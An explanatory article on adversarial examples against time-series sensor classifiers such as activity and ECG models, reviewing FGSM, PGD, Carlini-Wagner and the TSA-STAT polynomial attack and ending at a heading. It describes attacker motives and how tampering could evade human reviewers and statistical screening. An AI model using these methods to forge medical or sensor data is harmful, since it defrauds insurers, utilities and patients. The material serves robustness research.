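# Realistic adversarial examples for wearable and time-series sensor data

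## Sensor classifiers and adversarial examples

Sensors in phones, smartwatches and medical monitors record movement, heartbeats or brain activity as streams of numbers. A classifier, usually a neural network trained on labelled recordings, assigns those streams to categories such as walking or sitting, or a normal or irregular heart rhythm. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, within a stated limit, so that a classifier mislabels it. Most early research on adversarial examples concerned images, where a viewer can see at a glance that an altered picture of a panda still shows a panda. Few people can check an acceleration trace that way, so researchers working with sensor signals have had to decide what counts as a realistic alteration and how to enforce it.

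### From readings to labels

Human activity recognition (HAR), the task of labelling what a person is doing from sensor signals, is a convenient running example. In *Activity Recognition using Cell Phone Accelerometers*, Kwapisz, Weiss and Moore (2010) asked 29 volunteers to carry an Android phone in a front trouser pocket while they walked, jogged, climbed stairs, descended stairs, sat and stood. The phone's accelerometer recorded acceleration along three axes 20 times a second. The researchers cut the recordings into ten-second segments of 200 readings per axis and labelled each segment with one of the six activities. The resulting dataset, WISDM (Wireless Sensor Data Mining), became a standard benchmark. The WISDM Lab's release holds 1,098,207 readings, 38.6% of them from walking and only 4.4% from standing.

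Each such segment, called a window, is a fixed-length series of readings that the classifier labels as one input. Each axis is a channel. A window with n channels and T time steps is an n × T grid of numbers, so a WISDM window, with n = 3 and T = 200, contains 600 numbers. Windows can overlap, so a single reading can contribute to more than one label.

The 600 numbers are far from independent. Gravity adds a steady 9.8 m/s² toward the ground, which is along the phone's vertical axis for every activity except sitting. In Kwapisz and colleagues' plots, the vertical axis peaks about every half second during walking, every quarter second during jogging, and every three quarters of a second during stair climbing. The forward axis shows matching but lower peaks.

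Kwapisz and colleagues condensed each window into 43 summary features, such as the average of each axis and the time between peaks, before training a classifier. Their neural network labelled 98.3% of jogging windows correctly but only 44.3% of windows from descending stairs, which it often mistook for climbing stairs. Later classifiers do without hand-made features. *Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features* (Belkhouja and Doppa, 2022) feeds the whole 3 × 200 window into a convolutional network, which slides small learned filters along the time axis. The network computes a score, called a logit, for each of the six activities. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities, and the activity with the highest probability becomes the label.

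### The formal definition

Write X for the original window, F for the classifier and X′ for the altered window. In the usual definition, which Belkhouja and Doppa state for time series before they argue against it, X′ is an adversarial example of X if

F(X′) ≠ F(X) and ‖X′ − X‖ₚ ≤ ε.

The difference δ = X′ − X is the perturbation, and ε is the norm limit, a cap on the perturbation's size. Two ways of measuring size dominate:

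- The l-infinity norm is the largest absolute change to any single reading. Under a limit of 0.1, every one of the 600 readings may move by up to 0.1.
- The l2 norm is the Euclidean length of the perturbation: the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

The l2 and l-infinity limits allow different perturbations. Changing all 600 readings by 0.1 gives an l2 norm of 0.1 × √600, or about 2.45. An l2 limit of 2.45 therefore allows this small, even change, but it also allows a spike of 2.45 in a single reading if the others are unchanged. An l-infinity limit of 0.1 allows only the small, even change. The size of the change that ε allows also depends on the units. In raw WISDM data, 0.1 is about 1% of gravity, but many experiments first rescale each channel, after which 0.1 corresponds to a different physical change.

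The definition relies on the norm, rather than a direct check, to ensure that X′ still records the original activity. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) accept norms as reasonable approximations of human perception for images, while conceding that none is perfect. For sensor signals, Belkhouja and Doppa argue that a perturbation within the limit can turn a window into one that belongs to another class.

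*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that such small changes can alter a label because neural networks behave largely linearly. A purely linear score multiplies each reading by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker moves every reading by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the effects add up to a shift of ε times the average size of a weight times the number of readings. With ε = 0.1, weights of size 0.05 and 600 readings, the shift is 3. Random noise of the same size typically shifts the score by only about 0.12, because most of it cancels out. The attacker therefore benefits from having many readings and from choosing each change separately.

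### Four ways to compute a perturbation

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, applies the linear argument to a real network in one step. The attacker first computes the loss L, a number that grows as the network gives the correct label y a lower probability. Backpropagation, the same procedure that developers use in training, then yields the gradient of the loss: how much L would rise or fall with a small change to each reading. Finally the attacker adds ε to every reading with a positive gradient and subtracts ε from every reading with a negative one:

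X′ = X + ε · sign(∇L(X, y)).

A network is only roughly linear, so a direction that raises the loss near X may stop doing so further out. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) introduced the basic iterative method (BIM, also written iFGSM), which takes many steps of a smaller size α instead. After each step, it clips every value to within ε of the original and recomputes the gradient at the new point.

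Projected gradient descent (PGD) generalises the procedure. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) start from a random point inside the allowed region, take a gradient step, and then project the result, which means moving it to the nearest allowed point. For an l-infinity limit, projection is the same clipping as in BIM. For an l2 limit, it shrinks an overlong perturbation to length ε. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, though they could not exclude isolated worse cases. Their evidence comes from images. PGD also requires a projection that can be computed, and Belkhouja and Doppa found no straightforward one for limits on a signal's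 statistics.

Carlini and Wagner turn the problem round. FGSM, BIM and PGD fix the size of the perturbation and push the loss as high as they can. The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong label t, by minimising

‖δ‖ + c · f(X + δ), where f(X′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(X′)ᵢ − Z(X′)ₜ , −κ ).

Here Z(X′)ᵢ is the logit for class i. The inner difference is positive while any other class has a higher logit than t, and negative once t has the highest. The constant κ sets how large a lead the attacker wants. Once the difference reaches −κ, the term stops falling, so further confidence does not improve the objective. A second constant, c, weighs the attack's success against the size of the perturbation, and Carlini and Wagner find it by repeated search. A change of variables keeps every pixel within its valid range. The equivalent for an accelerometer would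 be the range that the device can report, such as ±16 g. Because the distance is a term in a sum, a researcher can replace it without working out a projection. Belkhouja and Doppa keep f but replace the norm with a comparison of statistical features.

### Terms for what an attacker knows and wants

All four methods need gradients, so they assume a white-box attack, in which the attacker has access to the classifier's internals. A black-box attacker has no such access. Some black-box attackers can submit windows, observe the labels, and train a substitute classifier on them. Others, as in the black-box experiments of Belkhouja and Doppa, send no queries and rely on transfer, the tendency of examples made against one classifier to succeed against another.

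A targeted attack tries to make the classifier output one chosen wrong label, such as jogging for a window of sitting data. An untargeted attack is easier because any of the five wrong labels will do. A universal attack applies one perturbation or transformation to many inputs, whereas the methods above compute a new perturbation for each window.

The phrase "adversarial learning" causes confusion because in HAR papers it often means training that removes differences between people. In *Embedded Inter-Subject Variability in Adversarial Learning for Inertial Sensor-Based Human Activity Recognition*, for example, Calatrava-Nicolás, Miyauchi and colleagues (2025) train a network until a second network can no longer tell whether two windows come from the same person.

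### Image attacks on the UCR archive

Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification*, applied FGSM and BIM to time series on a large scale. They knew of one earlier attack, against a nearest-neighbour classifier on a single simulated dataset. They tested all 85 datasets then in the UCR archive, a public collection of single-channel series ranging from engine noise to the light spectra of coffee beans. They trained a deep convolutional residual network (ResNet) on each dataset and then perturbed the test series with ε = 0.1. Their BIM clips each time step separately, so the limit is l-infinity, although Belkhouja and Doppa later described the study as using l2.

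FGSM reduced the network's accuracy by 43.2% on average and BIM by 56.89%, though Ismail Fawaz and colleagues do not say whether these are percentage points or shares of the original accuracy. FGSM lowered accuracy from 100% to 50% on a two-class coffee dataset, and BIM lowered it from 80% to 21% on a dataset of Spanish and French hams. The same altered series also transferred to a different convolutional network, reducing its accuracy by 38.2% for FGSM and 42.8% for BIM.

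Short series resisted attacks better. The dataset with the shortest series in the archive, at 24 time steps, was the second hardest to attack, and successfully attacking the example series the researchers plotted from it required a limit of 0.3 or more. The linear argument implies this, since fewer readings leave fewer small effects to add up. Larger limits made BIM more effective, but not FGSM. On engine-noise data, BIM reduced accuracy almost to zero, while FGSM's single large steps overshot.

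The study by Ismail Fawaz and colleagues showed that time-series networks are about as easy to mislead as image networks, but it revealed less about how realistic the adversarial examples were. They called the added noise imperceptible, as researchers do for images. Each series had only one channel, so they could not test whether channels agreed with one another.

### Where someone could alter the stream

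Ismail Fawaz and colleagues also listed people with a motive to fool a classifier: a claimant who tampers with medical records to obtain reimbursement, a thief who hides electricity use from a smart meter, and a carmaker that wants to pass an emissions test. An attacker still needs access to the data, and can do different things at each point along its path. A wearable's readings pass from the body to the sensor, usually over a radio link to a phone or the internet, and on to a server.

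| Place | What an attacker could change | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Body | How the wearer moves, or how the device sits on the body | Nobody can move precisely enough to produce 600 separately chosen changes |
| Sensor | Single readings as the device records them | The rest of the window does not exist yet; other sensors still record the true movement |
| Radio link | Readings in transit, one by one or in batches | Encryption and authentication; holding readings back causes a delay |
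| Server | Complete windows, in every channel | Access controls |

An attacker who alters readings at the sensor faces a timing problem that the standard attacks don't account for. FGSM and its successors compute the gradient on a complete window, but a WISDM window takes ten seconds to complete, so the attacker would have to alter the first reading before the last one exists. A universal perturbation prepared in advance avoids this problem, but it must work wherever the window begins. Windows may also overlap. Calatrava-Nicolás and colleagues, for example, let successive windows share half their readings, so most changes would have to work in two windows at once.

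Ismail Fawaz and colleagues, like Belkhouja and Doppa, altered stored test data in software. Their experiments therefore correspond to an attacker at the server, which is the most favorable position for an attacker in the table. An attacker there might simply overwrite the label. Adversarial examples make more sense for a person who supplies the data but doesn't control the classifier, such as the claimant with the medical records.

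### Attackers and testers

Much of this research serves people who are testing classifiers rather than attacking them. A developer may want the worst inputs within some limit to learn how a classifier fails, and can give herself white-box access to the model and to every complete window. Carlini and Wagner explain that each successful attack puts an upper bound on a network's robustness, because it proves that an error lies at least that close to the original input. A weak attack gives a misleadingly high bound. Defensive distillation, a training method, had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded against it on every image they tried.

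An attacker needs realism to get away with altering a signal. She must be able to produce the altered signal with the access she has, and it must not alert a human reviewer or a program that screens for tampering. She may not care whether the altered window still reflects the activity originally recorded, such as sitting. For example, a wearer who wants credit for a jog that never happened can use a forged signal that any expert would call jogging.

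That same forgery is no use to a tester, because a classifier that labels a genuine jogging signal as jogging has made no mistake. The tester needs the true class to stay the same. She also needs a signal that could occur in use, or she may end up fixing failures that no wearer would encounter. It matters little whether the change is noticeable, since a loose strap or an odd gait can leave an obvious mark on a trace and still be a fair test.

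## What makes an altered signal realistic

Researchers call adversarial examples "valid", "imperceptible" or "realistic", often without saying which property they mean. For sensor signals, four properties matter, and a signal can have one but lack another.

### Four separate requirements

An altered signal is label-preserving if it still has the original's true class. Suppose a tester takes ten seconds of accelerometer readings from the phone of someone walking, then adds 0.3 m/s² to one reading, subtracts it from the next, and so on. The large peaks of each stride remain, so the true class is still walking. But the altered signal is implausible, because no leg shakes a phone back and forth ten times a second with exactly the same strength for ten seconds.

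A signal is plausible if it could have come from the real data, whether or not it resembles a particular original. If an attacker replaces a walking window with a genuine jogging window, the new window is plausible because a real phone recorded it, but it is not label-preserving.

A signal is physically consistent if a real body and device could produce it, with all channels agreeing. For example, a phone carried upside down records gravity on its vertical axis with the opposite sign, so that signal is physically consistent. But if everyone in the dataset carried the phone upright, the signal is implausible because it resembles nothing in the real data.

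An altered signal is concealed if neither a human nor a trained detector notices that it was altered. For example, when someone stands still, the vertical axis of a window is a nearly flat line at 9.8 m/s². If an attacker raises the whole line to 10.8, a reader who looks only at the shape of the plot will notice nothing. But the window is no longer physically consistent, because the three axes of a correctly calibrated phone at rest must combine to give 9.8.

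The channels of a real recording are physically consistent with each other, so a perfect test of plausibility would catch inconsistencies between channels. A test that examines each channel alone would accept a window that combined the accelerometer channels of one walk with the rotation channels of another, even though the two sets come from different strides.

Label preservation is especially hard to check for sensor signals. WISDM's labels record what the volunteers were doing, not someone's interpretation of the trace, and no volunteer's movements produced the altered window. Its true class can only mean the activity most likely to have produced those readings, and a window somewhere between climbing and descending stairs may have no clear class.

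*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) draws similar distinctions for attacks in general. Some attackers must preserve the content of a particular original. The paper's example is a pirate who streams a boxing match and tries to evade a copyright filter. The pirate can crop the picture or film it off a television screen, because viewers will tolerate obvious changes as long as they can follow the fight. Other attackers have no original to preserve and can submit any input that looks real to a human.

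Gilmer and colleagues separate both cases from an indistinguishable change, which a human could not detect even with the original for comparison. They found no compelling security scenario that required such a change. For example, someone who reviews a suspicious heart recording normally has no untampered copy to compare it with. A norm limit still restricts how far the altered signal can differ from the original.

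### The argument against norm limits

Belkhouja and Doppa object to norm limits mainly because the limits do not ensure label preservation. Their argument has four steps:

1. An adversarial example keeps the label of the original, so it is valid only if its true class has not changed.
2. The standard definition leaves this to the norm limit, and so assumes that every signal within ε of the original has the same true class.
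3. In time-series datasets, some signals of different classes lie closer together than the length of the perturbations that standard attacks produce.
4. Standard attacks can therefore produce signals that belong to another class.

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) examines the assumption in step 2. A classifier is too sensitive if its output changes when the true class has not, and too invariant if its output stays the same when the true class has changed. If every change within ε preserves the true class, only sensitivity errors can occur within that limit. Otherwise, both kinds of error can occur, and reducing one may increase the other.

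For step 3, Belkhouja and Doppa give figures from two datasets. One, Chlorine Concentration, contains single-channel series of 166 time steps in three classes. Some series from different classes lie within an l2 distance of 0.3 of each other, and FGSM with ε = 0.3 produced an average perturbation of about 0.3.

The units of that comparison are unclear. FGSM moves nearly every reading by the full ε, so a perturbation with ε = 0.3 has a Euclidean length of about 0.3 × √166, or 3.9. If 0.3 is the average change per reading but the distance between classes is a full Euclidean length, the perturbation is about 13 times that distance. If both figures are averages per reading, the two are about equal. In either case, the perturbation is long enough for the argument.

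The other dataset, Human Activities and Postural Transitions (HAPT), has six channels, 200 time steps and 12 classes. The Carlini-Wagner attack changed at least one reading by 1.5 or more in several signals, although many pairs of signals from different classes differ by less than 1.5 at every reading. Belkhouja and Doppa report similar findings for most of their other datasets but give no figures.

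*Security and Robustness of Time-Series Machine Learning*, a set of slides on Washington State University's website, tabulates the smallest normalised l2 distance between any window of one WISDM class and any window of another.

| | Class 6 | Class 5 | Class 4 | Class 3 | Class 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | 0.007 | 0.009 | 0.011 | 0.009 | 0.015 |
| Class 2 | 0.012 | 0.014 | 0.012 | 0.014 | |
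| Class 3 | 0.007 | 0.008 | 0.011 | | |
| Class 4 | 0.008 | 0.008 | | | |
| Class 5 | 0.003 | | | | |

The slides do not name the classes, but Belkhouja's doctoral dissertation, *New Directions in Robust Time-Series Machine Learning* (2024), gives unnormalised distances for three named classes. Dividing these distances by 600, the number of readings in a window, gives the values in the table, so classes 1, 2 and 3 are walking, jogging and climbing stairs. If the remaining classes follow the order in which Belkhouja lists the activities, they are descending stairs, sitting and standing. Sitting and standing would then be the closest pair, as expected for two activities with almost no movement.

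The slides do not compare these distances with the size of any attack, but this is easy to do if the attack uses the same units. An FGSM perturbation with ε = 0.1 has a Euclidean length of 2.45, which exceeds the gap of about 1.8 between Classes 5 and 6 but none of the other fourteen gaps. With ε = 0.3, the length is 7.35, which exceeds at least ten of the fifteen. The argument is therefore much stronger against large limits than against small ones. Belkhouja and Doppa kept ε below 0.4 for FGSM and PGD, partly for this reason.

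In image datasets, by contrast, the usual attack limits can be too small to turn one training image into another of a different class. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured the l-infinity distance from each image to the nearest training image of another class. Among the training images of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the smallest distance was 0.737, while the usual attack limit is 0.1. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the smallest distance was 0.212 and the usual limit is 0.031.

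Yang and colleagues also prove that if classes lie at least 2r apart, some classifier can label every example correctly and keep each label unchanged for any perturbation up to r. The safe limit is half the gap because larger regions around two examples from different classes could overlap, and a signal in the overlap would need both labels. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) uses this limit to test classifiers, but notes that it has no connection to what people can perceive.

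By this standard, Belkhouja and Doppa's comparison is too lenient toward norm limits. In Belkhouja's figures, the closest window of another class is 3.91 away from a walking window. Once the l2 limit exceeds half that distance, about 1.96, the same altered signal can be given both labels. An FGSM perturbation reaches this size at ε = 0.08.

### Does a longer perturbation change the class?

These distances show that a norm limit can admit signals of another class. For example, an l2 limit of 4 around that walking window includes a real window of some other activity. But an attack within the limit won't necessarily reach such a signal, because that also depends on the direction in which the attack changes the window.

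A perturbed walking window ends up closer to its neighbour from the other class (B) than to the original window (A) only if the perturbation carries it more than halfway along the line from A to B. A perturbation of length 3.91, the full distance between them, does this only if it points within 60 degrees of the direction from A to B. In a space of 600 readings, almost every direction is nearly perpendicular to that line. A perpendicular perturbation of the same length would leave the signal 5.53 from B, farther away than it started.

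Attacks follow the classifier's gradient rather than a random direction. If the classifier has learned the real differences between walking and standing, the gradient may well point toward standing windows, but if it relies on an accidental pattern in the data, the gradient may point toward signals that resemble no activity. The share of adversarial examples that change class therefore depends on the classifier and can't be determined from a table of distances alone.

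Belkhouja's own figures include perturbations that are larger than the gaps between classes but preserve the label. Rotating the phone by 210 degrees moves every walking window by at least 9.57, although the person is still walking. Each of the other five classes has a window within 8.84 of some walking window. For jogging, the rotation moves each window by at least 14.4, while the nearest window of another class is 7.26 away.

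Belkhouja uses the example of a rotated phone to argue against l2 certificates, which guarantee that a prediction stays the same within a stated distance. A guarantee wide enough to cover the rotation would force the classifier to give the same label to windows of other activities. This is a good argument against relying on the l2 norm, because Euclidean length does not separate changes that preserve the label from those that alter it. It also contradicts the simpler claim that a perturbation larger than the gap between activities must change the class.

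A smallest distance also depends on a single pair of windows, which may be atypical or mislabelled. In the WISDM table, the class closest to walking is Class 6, probably standing, rather than either of the stair classes. The smallest distance between them is 3.91, a typical difference of only 0.16 per reading. If the readings are in m/s², the window labelled walking shows too little movement for someone to be walking. More likely, the volunteer had paused, or the label began before the walk did. This inference is weaker if the researchers rescaled the data first.

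Such cases are common enough to matter. *Beyond Confusion* (2024), a study of activity recognition benchmarks, attributes part of the confusion between classes to coarse labelling and to activities that share movements or poses. Image datasets also have a few bad pairs. In SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, Yang and colleagues found one duplicated image with conflicting labels, so the smallest distance between classes was zero. They removed that image and a very noisy one, which together accounted for three of the 73,257 examples, and the distance rose to 0.094.

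A better measure would count how many windows have a neighbour of another class within the limit. Belkhouja and Doppa say that "many" HAPT signals do, which is more informative here than the WISDM minima, although they give no count. It would also help to know how far apart windows of the same class lie. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) uses the term misalignment for data in which an example lies closer to another class than to its own. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) found variants of MNIST with the same distance between classes but different accuracy under attack, so distance alone would not determine how robust a classifier can be.

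The most direct check is to ask people what an altered input shows. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019), researchers showed 40 people 100 images of handwritten digits, half of which they had altered to try to change the digit a person would see without changing the classifier's answer. Few people can read acceleration traces, so one substitute is to use alterations with a known effect on the label, such as turning the phone. Belkhouja and Doppa's TSA-STAT framework instead limits the change in a signal's statistical features.

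### What people notice in a plotted signal

An altered value is harder to hide from a human reader in a line plot than in a photograph. A 224-by-224 photograph has about 50,000 pixels and shows each value as a shade, so the eye blends a slightly lighter pixel with its neighbours. A line plot shows each value as a height, so changing one reading bends the line on both sides and leaves a spike. The plot of a single heartbeat may have fewer than 100 points, which makes the spike easier to notice.

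How visible a change is also depends on the scale of the plot. A zigzag of 0.3 m/s² almost disappears in a jogging trace that swings by 10 m/s² or more, but it dominates the plot of someone standing still. Raising every reading by 0.3 m/s² may change only the numbers on the axis, because plotting software usually fits the axis to the data. Both changes have the same l2 and l-infinity norms.

Wessell's honours thesis at Emory University, *The Evaluation of Distance Metrics for Generating Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), tested whether another distance matches human judgement better. Wessell ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on electrocardiogram (ECG) data with the l-infinity norm, the l2 norm, the Wasserstein distance, and weighted mixtures of the last two. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data* (2023) had proposed the Wasserstein distance on the grounds that the usual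 norms do not measure whether two time series are distinguishable.

The Wasserstein distance treats one curve as a pile of earth and measures the work needed to move it into the shape of another. For a single channel, Wessell computes it by keeping a running total of the differences between two curves and adding up the absolute value of that total at every time step:

W(u, v) = Σᵢ | Σⱼ≤ᵢ (uⱼ − vⱼ) |.

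A change that the next reading cancels therefore adds little to the distance. On a heartbeat of 96 time steps, alternately adding and subtracting 0.1 gives a distance of 4.8, while adding 0.1 throughout gives 465.6. The l2 norm is 0.98 in both cases. Someone looking at a plot, however, would probably find the zigzag more suspicious than the raised line.

For the reader study, Wessell recruited six medical professionals at Emory University Hospital who had experience analysing ECGs. They saw 13 real heartbeats and 206 altered ones, each plotted as a plain black line, and marked each as natural or computer-generated. The altered beats came from attacks on three neural networks and two datasets. To compare the distances fairly, Wessell mostly chose attack settings that succeeded 90% to 95% of the time, since strengthening an attack that already always succeeds only enlarges the perturbation.

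The readers judged 45.8% of the Wasserstein examples natural, against 43.1% for l-infinity and 40.0% for l2. The mixtures fell between 42.2% and 45.0%. None of the differences Wessell tested was statistically significant. Given the spread in the ratings, a gap as large as the one between Wasserstein and l2 would arise by chance about one time in five.

The readers also judged only 51.3% of the real heartbeats to be natural, about the 50% expected from random guessing. One of them told Wessell afterwards that physicians have little experience with plots of a single heartbeat. So although the Wasserstein distance came first, the study can't show that it tracks perception better than the alternatives. The readers were asked to spot fakes without seeing the originals, rather than to judge how similar two signals were. That task suits the question of concealment but doesn't directly test a measure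 of similarity. Wessell recommends showing both signals in future and using recordings of several heartbeats.

No formula has replaced human judgement, even for images, where that judgement is much easier to collect. *SCOOTER* (2025) compared people's ratings of altered images with 15 measures that score an altered image against its original. None tracked the ratings reliably across all six types of attack, and for some attacks certain measures gave better scores to images that people rated worse. Time-series papers that rely on computed measures alone therefore call for caution. *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification with Local Perturbations* (2025), for instance, assesses imperceptibility by l2 distance, dynamic time warping distance and the share of low-frequency change.

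### When nobody is looking

No one looks at most sensor streams. A phone carried all day produces 8,640 ten-second windows, and a fitness service has no reason to plot them. An attacker who alters them therefore gains nothing by making the signal look smooth.

The visibility of an alteration matters when someone examines the recording, as when a cardiologist reviews a heart trace that a watch has flagged. What she notices depends on her training, how the software draws the trace, and whether she has earlier recordings from the same patient. Those recordings could expose a forged trace that looks ordinary on its own.

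A screening program can check the numbers themselves, so a simple calculation would find the standing window raised to 10.8 m/s², however ordinary the plot looked. Researchers can also train detectors to recognise the output of a particular attack. Gilmer and colleagues point out that whether this works depends on who moves first. If the attacker commits to a method, the defender can collect examples of its output and learn to detect them. If the attacker knows the detector, she can design signals that evade it too, as Carlini and Wagner did when they defeated many published detection methods for images.

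## Keeping the statistical features of the original signal

A program that screens sensor data for tampering might first check simple statistics, such as the mean and spread of each channel. Belkhouja and Doppa designed an attack, TSA-STAT (Time-Series Attacks via STATistical Features), that keeps a few such statistics close to those of the original signal, instead of using a norm to limit the change in the readings themselves. They point out that analysts already use statistics to study time series and that classifiers can label series well from statistical features. They conjecture that defining adversarial examples by such features suits time series better than defining them by norms.

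### Limits on features

Let S₁ to Sₘ be the chosen features. Under the new definition, X′ is an adversarial example of X if

F(X′) ≠ F(X) and ‖Sᵢ(X′) − Sᵢ(X)‖∞ ≤ εᵢ for every feature i.

Each Sᵢ(X) contains one number per channel, and the l-infinity norm is the largest change in that feature across the channels. If the limit for the mean is 0.1 m/s², no channel's mean may change by more than 0.1 m/s², however much individual readings change. Each feature has its own limit because the features have different units.

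The experiments use five features, though never all five at once:

- The mean, μ, is the average reading. On an accelerometer it mostly reflects how gravity divides among the axes, and so how the phone is oriented.
- The standard deviation, σ, measures the spread around the mean. It grows with the vigour of the movement.
- Skewness is the average cubed deviation from the mean, divided by σ³. It is positive when the largest deviations lie mostly above the mean.
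- Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the deviations, divided by σ⁴, minus 3. It is high when a few readings are extreme.
- The root mean square (RMS) is the square root of the average squared reading.

Unlike norm limits, feature limits adapt to the signal. Suppose an attacker alternately adds and subtracts 0.3 m/s² on the vertical axis. If the person is standing and that channel has a standard deviation of 0.1, the zigzag raises it to about 0.32. If the person is jogging and the standard deviation is 5, it rises only to about 5.01. The limit therefore restricts the zigzag most where it would be most visible in a plot. A single spike of 2.45 m/s² in the standing channel hardly changes the mean, but it raises the kurtosis from around 0 to more than 100.

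Another advantage is that the five features barely change when the signal shifts slightly in time. If a walking pattern starts a few readings later, the person is still walking, but the peaks no longer line up with the original's, and the Euclidean distance can be large.

### A polynomial in place of a perturbation

Instead of adding a perturbation directly, TSA-STAT applies a polynomial of degree d:

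X′ = a₀ + a₁X + a₂X² + … + a_d Xᵈ.

Each coefficient aₖ is a grid of n × T numbers, the same shape as the window, and the powers and products are computed separately for each reading. At degree 1, every reading has its own multiplier and offset, so a WISDM window of 600 readings needs 1,200 coefficient values. At degree 2, it needs 1,800.

Belkhouja and Doppa want a transformation that preserves dependencies within the signal. Once the coefficients in their formula are fixed, each output reading depends only on the input reading at the same channel and time step. The rest of the window matters only while the attacker is computing the coefficients, so the formula doesn't match their description of the transformation as considering the entire window when it sets each output.

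### Two losses

To find the coefficients, the attacker minimises the sum of two losses by gradient descent. The label loss is the Carlini-Wagner term with ρ in place of −κ:

L_label = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(X′)ᵢ − Z(X′)ₜ , ρ ), with ρ < 0.

As before, Z(X′)ᵢ is the logit for class i and t is the chosen wrong label. Without the floor ρ, gradient descent could lower the total loss indefinitely by making the classifier more confident in t, and neglect the statistics. Once the label loss reaches ρ, the total can fall further only if the statistical loss does.

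Belkhouja and Doppa set ρ to −20, which requires a lead of 20 logits. With that lead, softmax gives t a probability nearly 500 million times that of the runner-up. They chose this value because examples with a smaller lead worked less well on new windows and on other classifiers, while a larger lead slowed the search.

The statistical loss adds up the largest change in each feature:

L_stat = Σᵢ ‖Sᵢ(X′) − Sᵢ(X)‖∞.

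This is a penalty rather than a strict limit. With a strict limit, PGD would have to move each intermediate result to the nearest allowed signal. For the mean and standard deviation alone, it could do this easily by shifting each channel to the right mean and rescaling its deviations to the right spread. Skewness and kurtosis involve third and fourth powers, and no similarly simple formula gives the nearest signal that satisfies all the limits. A penalty avoids this step because gradient descent needs only the gradient of each feature.

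The drawback is that the attack can succeed while a feature is still outside its limit. Belkhouja and Doppa ran the search for at most 5,000 steps and accepted an example once the loss fell below 0.1. If that threshold applies to the combined loss, as their notation suggests, a label loss of −20 could offset a statistical loss of 20. They report that the feature differences converged in their tests and so met the limits in practice, but they don't give values for the limits εᵢ.

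Equal weights also make the penalty depend on units. Belkhouja and Doppa gave both losses a weight of 1, and the statistical loss adds the features together. A change of 0.1 m/s² in the mean therefore adds as much to the penalty as a change of 0.1 in skewness, although the first may come from a slight tilt of the phone and the second may be invisible. Rescaling the data shifts this balance.

### One window or many

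For a single window, the attacker starts from random coefficients and updates them until the loss is low enough or the step limit is reached. Neither loss measures the distance between X′ and X, so the attack can produce any signal that has the required statistics and gets the wrong label, even if its readings are far from the original values.

The universal version finds coefficients that work on many windows. For a chosen target class t, it goes through a set of training windows as follows:

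1. Ask the classifier for the window's label. If the label is already t, skip the window.
2. Take the set of coefficients that belongs to that label.
3. Compute the gradient of the combined loss for this window with respect to those coefficients.
4. Move the coefficients a small step against the gradient.

The single-window attack is the same procedure with one window in the set. For six activities, the universal attack produces five useful sets of coefficients for each target, one for each starting label, or 30 sets in all. The attack is therefore universal only within a class. To attack a new window, the attacker looks up the set for the window's predicted label and applies the polynomial, without computing more gradients.

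The universal version suits live data better than attacks that need the whole window. Each output depends on only one input reading, so an attacker who controls the sensor could alter readings as they arrive. The attacker would still have to know where the classifier's window begins and choose the coefficients before the classifier has labelled that window. The previous window's label would often work for choosing them, since people usually walk for longer than ten seconds.

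### What the polynomial adds

Belkhouja and Doppa justify the polynomial with a theorem that, under the same limits on features, polynomial transformations of degree 1 or more allow more adversarial examples than additive perturbations. In the 2022 paper's formula, the set of polynomial outputs contains the set of additive outputs, which allows the two to be equal. In their 2023 summary of the work, they claim that the polynomial set is strictly larger, and Belkhouja repeats this stronger claim in his dissertation.

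For a single window, the stronger claim is false because polynomial transformations and additive perturbations can produce the same set of examples. Adding δ = X′ − X to X gives any output X′ that a polynomial can produce. The limits on features depend only on X and X′, so whether X′ satisfies them doesn't depend on which method produced it. The polynomial can also reproduce every additive example, by setting a₁ to 1, a₀ to δ and the other coefficients to zero.

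The published proof reaches the other conclusion because it treats δ as a constant and the polynomial's higher terms as dependent on X. But for a single window, X is fixed, so those terms only add constants.

The argument does hold when several windows share their coefficients. Suppose two walking windows have readings of 1 and 3 at the same position, and the attacker wants both to become 2. No single offset can raise the first and lower the second, but a polynomial of degree 1 can, with a₀ = 2 and a₁ = 0. A polynomial of degree d can produce any desired values at a given position for d + 1 windows if their original readings there all differ.

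In that small example, the polynomial succeeds by discarding the original readings. The same could happen across a whole window if every coefficient except a₀ is zero, because the attack then replaces every input with the same fixed signal. The statistical loss discourages this when the inputs have different means and spreads, but it doesn't rule out a fixed signal with typical walking statistics and the shape of another activity.

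Belkhouja and Doppa compared polynomial degrees using universal attacks on WISDM, where degree 0 was an ordinary additive perturbation. Degree 0 worked, and degrees 1 and above worked better, but the gain was no longer significant from degree 3 onward. They saw similar patterns on the other datasets and used degrees 1 and 2 throughout to save computation.

For single windows, the polynomial can change how the search proceeds, but it gives the attacker no new signals to choose from. A small gradient step on a₀ and a₁ moves a reading x by an amount proportional to 1 + x². On raw accelerometer data, a reading of 9.8 would move about 97 times as far as a reading of 0 for the same gradient, which might help or hinder the search.

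### From nine features to four

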